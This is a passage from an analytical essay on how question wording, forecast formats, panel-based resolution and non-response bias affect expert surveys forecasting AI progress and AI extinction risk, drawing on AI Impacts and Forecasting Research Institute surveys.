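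Unpacking fits the date for AI researchers better than anchoring does, because each respondent had to imagine a machine doing a particular job they know well. The medians for the other three named jobs were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople and 30 for surgeons. Anchoring on these should have pulled the date for AI researchers earlier.

AI Impacts could test these explanations separately by splitting people into four groups. Two groups would forecast when machines could do every task (HLMI), and two would forecast when machines could do every job. In each pair, only one group would first go through the series about particular jobs. If the series leads people to give later dates, the group that goes through it should also give later dates for HLMI. If the word "occupation" is responsible, both groups forecasting jobs should give later dates than the groups forecasting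 tasks, with or without the series. The existing survey changes the word, the series and the instruction about disruption together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

AI Impacts also approaches the question indirectly, by asking researchers how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. An answer of a fifth of the distance in five years implies 25 years in total at the same speed. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years to human-level performance, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation of labour. But this is weak support for the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

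### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other large difference comes from the format of the question. In 2016, two groups of researchers read the same definition of HLMI. Those asked to name the year by which it had an even chance of arriving put that year 40 years away. Those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

The two groups happened to give answers about the same point in time for several other milestones too. The table compares them, using the 2016 medians:

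| Milestone | Years ahead | Probability, if asked for a year | Probability, if asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Full automation of labour | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The question's format made no difference to the ten-year forecast for truck drivers, but it changed the forecast for AI researchers by 40 percentage points. Wherever the groups disagreed, people who gave probabilities were more doubtful. AI Impacts had found the same pattern for most of the milestones it tested on paid online workers, so it is not only AI researchers who answer this way.

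The effect of wording also persisted in later rounds. In 2023, the combined forecast for an even chance of HLMI was 17 years among people who named years and 34 years among people who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two forecasts.

One possible cause is that asking for the year in which the probability reaches 90% seems to imply that it will. People could write "never", and some did, but doubtful respondents might feel that they are supposed to give a date. Someone filling in probabilities can express the same doubt by entering low numbers.

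The years listed in a question may also influence the answers. The HLMI question asks for probabilities in 10, 20 and 40 years. (The 40 should have been 50, as in the other questions, but AI Impacts made a mistake in 2016 and has kept it so that the rounds remain comparable.) A respondent might see 40 years as a long time in this context and be reluctant to go much above 50%, or might anchor on a low figure for 10 years and not raise it enough for the later dates.

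Some people misunderstand the format and divide 100% between the three periods, instead of giving the probability that the milestone will have happened by the end of each. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, 30% in the next 10 and 50% in the 20 after that. They should answer 20%, 50% and 100%, but might enter 20%, 30% and 50%, which makes their forecast look much later than it is.

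AI Impacts removes answers in which the probability falls over time. In 2023, about 200 of some 2,750 people gave at least one such answer. AI Impacts also removes answers that add up to 100% if the same person gave a falling series elsewhere. The rising series in the example would stay in the data if that person had made no other mistake. But this misunderstanding would have to be very common to move a median from 50% to 30%, so it probably explains only a small part of the difference.

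A survey on a different subject found no such gap. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would exist that perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Their respondents also answered in one of two formats. For the AI researchers, the medians were:

| Asked for a probability | Asked for a year |
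|---|---|
| 1% that such a system existed in 2024 | 10% by 2030 |
| 25% by 2034 | 50% by 2050 |
| 70% by 2100 | 90% by 2100 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the question formats (p = 0.88); chance alone would often produce a difference at least as large.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't universal, but the two formats still produced different answers for the end of the century. Researchers asked to name a year gave a 90% chance by 2100, while those asked to name a probability gave 70%, a difference in the same direction as in AI Impacts' survey. Around 2034 the difference seems to reverse. A straight line between the first group's answers of 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050 gives 18% by 2034, below the second group's 25%. The two curves therefore seem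 to cross, which a test of the 50% dates would not detect. The test also appears to have pooled the researchers with the public, so it doesn't show that researchers alone are unaffected.

Dreksler and colleagues point out that nobody could choose "never" when asked for a year, which may have made those forecasts too early. That should have widened the gap between the year and probability questions. But their probability questions went up to 2100, while AI Impacts' question about HLMI stops at 40 years. If a short range of dates makes people cautious, a longer one might remove some of the effect. An experiment could test this by giving one group 10, 20 and 40 years and another 10, 40 and 75.

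### Extinction and the odds of being struck by lightning

Wording also affects estimates of events that people consider unlikely. In 2023, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

| Version | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
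| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair given how much answers to other questions have shifted. But respondents gave the second version a higher probability than the first, as they had in 2022, even though it describes a narrower event. Any catastrophe that people suffer because they can't control AI is also one caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more probable.

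Unpacking could explain this, since losing control of a machine is easier to imagine than an unspecified disaster. In the questions about jobs, though, details made people think the event was less likely in the near future. Details can apparently bring to mind either ways for something to happen or obstacles to it. Unpacking can therefore explain a shift in either direction after the fact, but it is much less useful for predicting one.

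The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risks, found a far larger effect among college-educated members of the public. Some of them saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked the ordinary question, about the difference between 5% and 1 in 15 million.

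An estimate of 1 in 15 million is fifty times smaller than the figure for lightning. The examples may have reminded people how small the chance of a rare event can be, or they may have acted as anchors that lowered the estimates. The format may matter too, because people who think in whole percentages have no option between 0% and 1%, while people filling in "1 in X" can write a million as easily as a hundred. The institute changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which had more effect.

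AI researchers who say 5% probably don't mean something tiny. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and thinks they should enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny fractions of a percent.

Grace adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found such an extreme effect. Even if others replicated it, somebody would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. She would also expect people who think about AI risk a lot to come across other rare events and lower their estimates. In 2023, however, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them.

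Her first argument counts against the idea that people round a tiny number up to 5%, but it assumes they have a tiny number in mind. Someone who only feels that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about could sincerely answer "5%" on a percentage scale and "1 in a million" after reading about lightning. The comparison with people who have thought more is also weak, because worry may have led them to think about it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

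Grace reasonably asks for evidence that the lower answers are better, but the higher answers need such evidence too. The experiment can't show which are right. It does show that, for these members of the public, answers depended far more on how the question was asked than on any fixed opinion. It is unknown whether AI researchers would change their answers as much, though Grace and colleagues suggest that training in quantitative subjects may partly protect them.

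Most forecasts of machine abilities are less exposed to this problem. People don't naturally express a 60% chance as "1 in 1.67", and a reminder of how rare lightning strikes are gives them little reason to lower it. The 2016 figure of 0.01% for full automation within 20 years is small enough to be an exception.

Some changes of wording have no visible effect. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. Both groups gave practically the same answers. Respondents chose from five options ranging from "much less" to "much more", and most probably had a rough opinion already. Knowing that you want more of something is much easier than knowing whether to expect it in 17 years or 34.

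### Do researchers have a belief before somebody asks?

Researchers may have real beliefs about when machines will reach these abilities, which each version of the question measures with some error. A good enough questionnaire could then get closer to what they think. But they may have no definite belief until they see the question, which then helps create one. In that case, there is no more exact belief for a better questionnaire to measure.

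The same question often gets nearly the same answer. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In 2023, AI Impacts added researchers from four publication venues it hadn't surveyed before, and their date was within about three months of the date from the original two. This consistency may be a sign that experts have an opinion before they are asked, but it isn't proof, because a question that creates an opinion will probably create similar opinions in similar people each time.

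The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is better evidence. The wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for an even chance of full automation of labour fell from 142 years to 93. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and researchers seem to have shortened their expectations by about 35% whichever question they got. We would expect this if both questions measured a single underlying belief on differently stretched scales.

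The earlier rounds fit this less well. Between 2016 and 2022, the estimated date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later. Only 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022 answered the question about full automation, so some of that change could be due to chance. A trend is more trustworthy if it appears under both wordings.

The most direct test would be to ask the same people both questions, perhaps a month apart so that they forget their first answers. If those who give early dates for HLMI also give early dates for full automation, their answers must partly reflect their own opinions. If the two sets of dates are barely related, we could learn little about individuals from their answers. AI Impacts can't check this with its existing data because it assigns each person only one of the questions.

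Many researchers may have a real but imprecise belief, such as "probably in a few decades, though I wouldn't be amazed if it took a century". Someone who believes this could honestly give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, or a 30% chance, depending on how the question is worded. A range of probabilities would describe this opinion better than either figure.

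This seems the most plausible explanation for the difference between years and probabilities. But it can't explain why similar people gave 10% in one group and 0.01% in another, because nobody's belief about the next 20 years is vague enough to comfortably include both. The two groups must have been thinking about different things. Either they understood "task" and "occupation" differently, or the series of questions about jobs made one group consider obstacles that the other had overlooked.

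Grace and colleagues conclude that if small changes in wording have large effects, even the combined answer to a question isn't an accurate guide, though they still think it is useful as one piece of evidence. Asking a question in several ways reveals the problem, but averaging the answers doesn't solve it. If one format gives the right date and the other is 17 years too late, the average is still 8.5 years too late.

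A question about common sense would probably be at least as sensitive to wording. Researchers who only read "computers surpass human common sense" might think of a chatbot that answers riddles. If they first had to say when a machine could look after a toddler near a hot stove, calm a quarrel at a wedding, and notice a cockroach in a wine glass, they might well give a later date. A survey could give each version to half of its respondents, then ask half of each group for the probability by a given year and the other half for the year when a given probability would be reached. If the answers from all four groups implied a chance near 60% by the same year, that estimate would be much more informative than the same estimate from one group.

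## Letting a future panel decide whether the event has happened

Suppose researchers gave machines a 60% chance of surpassing human common sense by 2040, no matter how the question was worded. Nobody could score that forecast in 2041, because no instrument measures common sense. One solution is to ask researchers to forecast a panel's vote instead: "In December 2040, will most members of a panel of experts say that machines have surpassed human common sense?" The vote count would then serve as the forecast's resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether the event has happened.

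Courts settle vague questions in a similar way. No law can list every way of driving carelessly, so a jury hears what the driver did and votes. A lawyer who gives a client a 60% chance of acquittal is predicting the jury's verdict, which isn't quite the same as judging whether the client drove carelessly.

Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's forecasts, doesn't need a later vote. Karger, Monrad and colleagues found in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that forecasters who used it were more accurate than a control group. But forecasters today all lack the evidence that panellists voting in 2040 will have from years of watching what machines do.

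### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute has used votes by a future panel in its monthly survey, which it launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three rounds: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

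Each round has five or six questions, with background information and past figures where they exist. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a round, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions each year to see whether the same people change their minds.

Experts who answer every round earn $2,000 a year, and superforecasters earn half that. The institute also offers prizes for the best written explanations and for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules. Prizes can weaken the incentive these rules create to report honest forecasts. If only the top few forecasters win, a cautious one will rarely be among them, so exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chances.

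To award prizes for accuracy, the institute must know what happened, and it prefers to rely on published data. For example, it will use companies' reports to find the share of American ride-hailing trips provided by driverless cars. If there are no data, it can ask panellists on the closing date for their best estimate of the true figure. To decide whether AI has substantially helped to solve one of seven famous mathematical problems, five mathematicians will vote on whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without it.

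One early question was whether AI's impact by 2040 would be closer to that of credit cards, electricity or the Industrial Revolution. The institute decided that this was too subjective to settle and offered prizes only for good explanations. Another broad question, about the general pace of progress, had a resolution criterion that caused a dispute.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

In 2025 panellists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. These are some of the details:

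| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | Does about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Does almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform it |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
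| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

An ability counted only if a machine had it reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone was using it. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which description fits best: slow, moderate or rapid progress. In 2025, the experts estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each one. Their average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

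The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that its report had mixed up three questions:

| Question | Kind of answer | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress by 2030? | A probability about machines | The main text |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | A probability about a vote | A footnote |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid"? | A predicted share, with no probability attached | The survey itself |

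One critic showed with an example how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, but also to choose "rapid" 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

More than two fifths of that 36% comes from cases in which the panel is wrong. Even if the panel had a 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer would be 28%. The two probabilities match only if the panel's mistakes cancel out or it never makes any.

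For the share of panellists, the critic imagined a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 13 if it wasn't. A forecaster who has to name one number should choose it according to the penalty for being wrong. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the weighted average:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 panellists, or 37%

If the penalty is simply the size of the error, the best answer is the more likely of the two outcomes, which is 13 panellists, or 23%. The critic gave 20 and 11 panellists instead, which would be right if the two possible numbers choosing "rapid" were 51 and 11. The institute squares the errors when it scores estimates of this kind, but few panellists can have worked this out in the middle of a survey.

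The calculation also works backwards. Suppose a panellist answered 23% and meant it as the weighted average. Their belief about rapid progress depends on how they expect the others to vote:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 5% | 51% |

The published 23% is therefore compatible with thinking rapid progress very unlikely or slightly more likely than not.

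The question is confusing even when the outcome will be obvious to everyone. Another critic compared it to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance might answer 100%, the more likely of the two. But if answers are scored by squared error, their best answer is 51%, even though they are sure it will be wrong. For an event as clear as an eruption, the best answer equals the forecaster's probability, but the critics complained that panellists couldn't be relied on to know this.

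### The correction and the defence

The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". This wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how forecasters understood it. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways.

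Researchers at the institute still defended asking forecasters to predict a vote. They wanted to learn who forecasts well, but they couldn't score a direct question about progress because people may disagree in 2030 about which description came true. They also argued that asking about a vote separates one person's opinion from the group's. Suppose an expert called Bob will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Asking him what the others will choose is more informative than asking what he thinks, and he can earn a reward for getting it right.

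The reply about Bob is only half convincing. If he predicts a 50% chance that the panel chooses "rapid", he may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will judge it correctly. Or he may feel certain whether progress will be rapid but think that the panel votes more or less at random. Readers can't tell which he believes from that one answer. The critic who worked through the numbers suggested asking panellists for their own probability of rapid progress, then for the panel's likely verdict, and perhaps for the share they would expect to agree with them. The institute could score the forecast of the verdict and still publish what people believed. This would take longer, but it seems well worth the time for a question so many readers cared about.

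The researchers also pointed out, fairly, that this was one question among many and that their main findings had other support. The general finding that the panel expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies doesn't depend on the 23%.

A separate complaint was that even the "slow" description was ambitious. One critic gave machines less than a 0.1% chance of reaching it by 2030, and noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect a capable household robot until 2032. Panellists who expected almost no progress could only choose "slow". The label may also have made that much progress seem like the minimum to expect.

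The researchers replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that longer questionnaires make people answer less carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people about three hours. The software part of the description therefore looks less ambitious than it did, but we can infer little from this about tasks involving dishwashers. None of this shows whether the label influenced the answers. To find out, the institute could show half of the panel an extra scenario in which AI hardly improves.

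### Most of the panel, some time before 2100

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

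This time the question was how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Because it concerns a majority, it avoids the confusion over shares. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

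The institute's headline for these results mentions 2050 without the condition. Someone who gave the median answers would put the chance of a majority by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. That person's estimate would reach 50% in about 2057, assuming a straight line between the published dates, and 60% in 2065. A newspaper could accurately report that person's view as "a 60% chance of AGI by 2065", but the medians may not match any real panellist's answers.

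A footnote to the results defines AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A machine that outperforms the tenth-best of a hundred accountants but not the best could meet the main definition but not this one. Both definitions leave out physical work, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as keeping a toddler away from a hot stove.

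The forecast also depends on the judgment of panellists who haven't been chosen yet. A panellist who was 40 in 2025 would be 115 in 2100, and the institute has so far promised only three years of surveys. Even with a panel in place, a system might exist for several years before most panellists agreed that it met the definition. The dates may also be too late because AI experts have recently expected progress to be slower than it was, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

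The next two rounds covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is about catastrophes and cybercrime, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* is about benefits such as longer lives.

### A vote on common sense

A survey could use the same method to settle whether computers have surpassed human common sense. The organisers would set a date, say December 2040, and require more than half of the panel to agree that it had happened. They would also decide in advance what kinds of people would vote, and give every voter the same evidence, such as recordings of machines and people dealing with several hundred everyday situations.

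Whoever sets up the panel would still have to define common sense. Otherwise, panellists who agree about what the machines can do might vote differently because some think common sense means reliability and others think it means good judgement. Holding a separate vote on each meaning would avoid this.

The choice of voters could also matter. The 2025 question described the expert panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but by the time the institute published its results, the shares were 22% and 20%. The institute has promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the membership changes significantly. The mix may make little difference to a vote on AI progress, since the two groups' forecasts were similar. But computer scientists may not be the right experts to judge common sense, and nurses or primary-school teachers might be better.

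The hardest problem is that the panel's standard may change over time. Suppose panellists in 2026 would say yes to a machine that does better than a typical adult in 80% of everyday situations, but by 2040 they have grown used to such machines and demand 95%. A machine that manages 90% would pass in 2026 and fail in 2040. A forecaster could therefore predict the machine's abilities perfectly and still be wrong about how the panel votes.

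Forecasters who expect drift will allow for it. Somebody might give machines an 85% chance of reaching the 80% level by 2040 and a 40% chance of reaching the 95% level. If they think the panel is equally likely to apply either standard, they should forecast

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40% = 62.5%

Readers would probably take this for an opinion about machines, although half of the forecaster's difficulty is guessing what people will demand of them.

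People's abilities can change too. In the spring 2026 survey, 58% of the experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next twenty years, while 39% of the public expected it to make them worse. If people do get worse, a machine could surpass them without improving. The institute's definition of AGI avoids this problem by comparing machines with professionals as they performed in 2025. A survey about common sense could do the same, but only if somebody records how people handle everyday situations now, since nobody in 2040 will be able to test people as they were in 2026.

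Organisers could measure drift by writing descriptions of imaginary machines and asking the panel to judge them now and in 2040. For example, they could describe a robot that runs a household well for a year but once leaves a child waiting at school. If 60% of panellists say today that this robot surpasses human common sense, but only 35% say so in 2040, the standard has risen or the panel's membership has changed. Comparing the answers of people who voted both times would help to separate these explanations.

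A panel could have good reason to adopt a higher standard. The creators of the Winograd schemas stopped treating a pass as proof of common sense once they saw how programs had passed, and a panel might learn something similar. It might also become stricter merely because an impressive ability had come to seem ordinary. The organisers would need the panellists' written reasons to tell which had happened, and they would have to decide before the vote whether either kind of change should affect the result.

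## Who is asked and who answers

To estimate whether machines will surpass human common sense, researchers could survey people who build AI, people who forecast well, or people who study how humans think. Each group knows things the others mostly don't. An AI researcher may know why a household robot keeps dropping cups. A good forecaster knows that projects run late, and checks how often similar predictions came true. A developmental psychologist knows what a three-year-old understands about a glass near the edge of a table, and how to test this without asking the child.

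AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. Grace and colleagues point out that these respondents may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Superforecasters have that skill but may have to learn about AI from briefing notes. None of the large surveys of AI researchers chooses respondents for their knowledge of human abilities.

For many milestones this hardly matters, since judging whether a machine has folded the laundry takes no expertise in psychology. But the chance that a machine will surpass human common sense also depends on how much common sense people have. Suppose an AI researcher gives a 90% chance that by 2040 a machine will deal sensibly with more than 75% of unfamiliar everyday situations, and a 45% chance that it will manage more than 95%. If the researcher assumes that ordinary adults manage 95%, the estimate for surpassing them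 is 45%. It rises to 90%, with the same beliefs about machines, if a psychologist has measured adults and found that they manage 75%. People who test AI do misjudge how well humans will perform. Wunderlich thought any human would know to drive to the car wash, but more than a quarter of the control group chose to walk.

Psychologists, however, have no special knowledge of how fast AI laboratories will improve their machines. They may also overrate the difficulty of whatever they study, as AI researchers perhaps do when they name computing jobs among the last that machines will take over. AI researchers are informed about machines, but their estimates also depend on an amateur's guess about people. It would probably work best for psychologists to write the test and measure how people do on it, for AI researchers to explain what stops current machines from passing, and for forecasters to read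 both and give the probability.

### Ways of choosing respondents

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who has published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. This rule is public, so outsiders can tell who was eligible. The rule gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it misses people who build AI inside companies without publishing.

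Organisers can include such people if they pick respondents themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its monthly panel includes top AI scientists and industry leaders, but who counts as "top" is a judgement, and another organiser would have drawn up a different list. The panel's superforecasters are the only respondents who qualified through the accuracy of their past forecasts, which were mostly about other subjects.

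Company leaders are worth asking because they know about systems their companies haven't released. But there are few of them, and they have money and reputations at stake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A survey of only company leaders would produce much earlier dates, and readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from inside knowledge.

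Some surveys are open to anyone. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers to predict benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Nobody can calculate a response rate for such a survey, because nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it. Those who respond presumably like forecasting and already follow the organisation's work. They can skip any question, so different questions may also draw different people.

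Organisers sometimes survey specialists from outside AI. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute asked respondents what they believe AI can do and how they weigh its risks against the strategic need to deploy it. Their answers are useful for predicting what governments will do but are weaker evidence about AI itself, because the respondents probably get much of their information on the subject from the experts whom other surveys question directly.

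### From 20,000 invitations to 2,778 answers

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 answered, a response rate it gives as 15%. It announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered a $50 payment. In the invitation, it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that researchers wouldn't decide whether to take part based on how they felt about AI's dangers.

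A response rate of 15% is not unusually low. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. A similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had 4,260 respondents, a rate of 4%, so the organisers must have sent roughly 100,000 invitations.

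Katja Grace considers the O'Donovan survey weaker in most relevant ways, though she organised a competing survey and so isn't a neutral judge. Besides the response rate, she objects that the organisers' method of choosing whom to invite isn't transparent and that they seem to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She adds that they don't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't.

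A simple formula shows how large the error can be. If r is the response rate, the average opinion of everyone invited is

r × (average of those who answer) + (1 − r) × (average of those who don't)

Suppose the people who answer a survey give machines a 60% chance of surpassing human common sense by 2040, and those who don't would have given 50%. At a response rate of 15%, the true average is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 50% = 51.5%, so the survey's figure is 8.5 points too high. At a rate of 4%, it is 9.6 points too high, so the higher rate removes only about one point of error if the two groups still differ by ten. Reminders and payments help mainly by persuading less interested people to answer, which should make the respondents more like everyone else.

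Surveying more people doesn't solve the problem either. With a perfectly random sample, a result of 50% would usually be within about two points of the truth for 2,778 people and about one and a half points for 4,260. Both margins are much smaller than an error of eight or nine points, and neither accounts for the people who didn't reply.

AI Impacts looked up public information about many of the people who hadn't answered. Women had responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their low response rate can't have changed the results much. If women's average answer to some question was 20 points below men's, it would have raised the overall average by about 0.7 points.

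People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. As a group, they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than the others and gave a higher median chance of extinction or a similar disaster. Grace concludes that respondents to a perfectly representative survey would have expected HLMI sooner and considered AI more dangerous, the opposite of what critics usually suspect.

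A survey can correct for differences like these by giving more weight to answers from groups with lower response rates. But it can only do this for traits that somebody can look up, such as where a researcher studied. Researchers don't usually list on their web pages how likely they think HLMI is by 2040.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, whose members work to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI. Its survey has repeatedly found that the median researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Critics suspect that the organisers' concerns have affected the result.

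Tom Dietterich, who had also commented on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, objects mainly to the questions. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents must assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

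Dietterich is right that the assumption matters, but it affects the questions about what HLMI would do to the world. Respondents who forecast when HLMI will arrive don't have to assume that it ever will. Grace also says that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction at all. In the 2023 results, more than half of the researchers thought that misinformation and several other such risks deserved substantial or extreme concern.

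The other suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Grace agrees that AI safety specialists probably were. A few people even wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But she has several reasons to think that this had little effect on the median:

- About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.
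- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have walked out in protest.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Almost all safety specialists would presumably say this, so they can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample.
- People who had thought about those effects only a little, or very little, also gave a median of 5%.

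The last of these is the most persuasive. People who can hardly remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it. If every respondent with a serious interest had not taken part, the median would have been the same.

Some researchers may also have refused because they dislike this kind of survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of those who didn't answer, or about 1,700 people, though Grace doubts this. If all of them would have put the chance of extinction below 5%, and everyone else who didn't answer resembled those who did, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. Grace reports that for at least one set of extinction questions, the answer at the 45th percentile is still 5%.

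This calculation assumes that the roughly 15,500 researchers who did not respond have the same opinions as those who did, which nobody has shown. Many people also choose 5% because it is a round number, so opinions could shift a fair amount without moving the median from 5%. Grace's evidence makes a huge distortion unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

It is also less informative about dates than about danger. An invitation about "the future of AI progress" might appeal most to people who expect a lot of progress, whether or not it worries them, and the survey's forecasts for HLMI or common sense would then be too early. The organisers could check by offering much more money, perhaps $500 each, to 200 randomly chosen researchers who didn't reply. If most of them then answered and gave similar dates, the original sample would look much more trustworthy. Müller and Bostrom tried something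 similar but got too few replies to learn from.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings, but both results could be true of the same people. Karanam, one of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Different samples may explain part of the difference, but a researcher can also think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, much as many people accept that they might die in a car crash and worry more about their rent.

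The O'Donovan survey also found that opinions varied by employer. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of respondents in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics favoured requiring creators' explicit permission even more than the public did. The organisers complained that a few powerful people drown out the range of opinion among researchers.

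Newspapers tend not to distinguish the people who answered a survey from the profession as a whole. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In an invented example, 15% of the researchers invited to take a survey respond, and 55% of those hold this view. If 48% of the non-respondents agree, the overall figure is 49%, so a seven-point difference between the two groups is enough to turn a majority into a minority.

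### Where researchers studied

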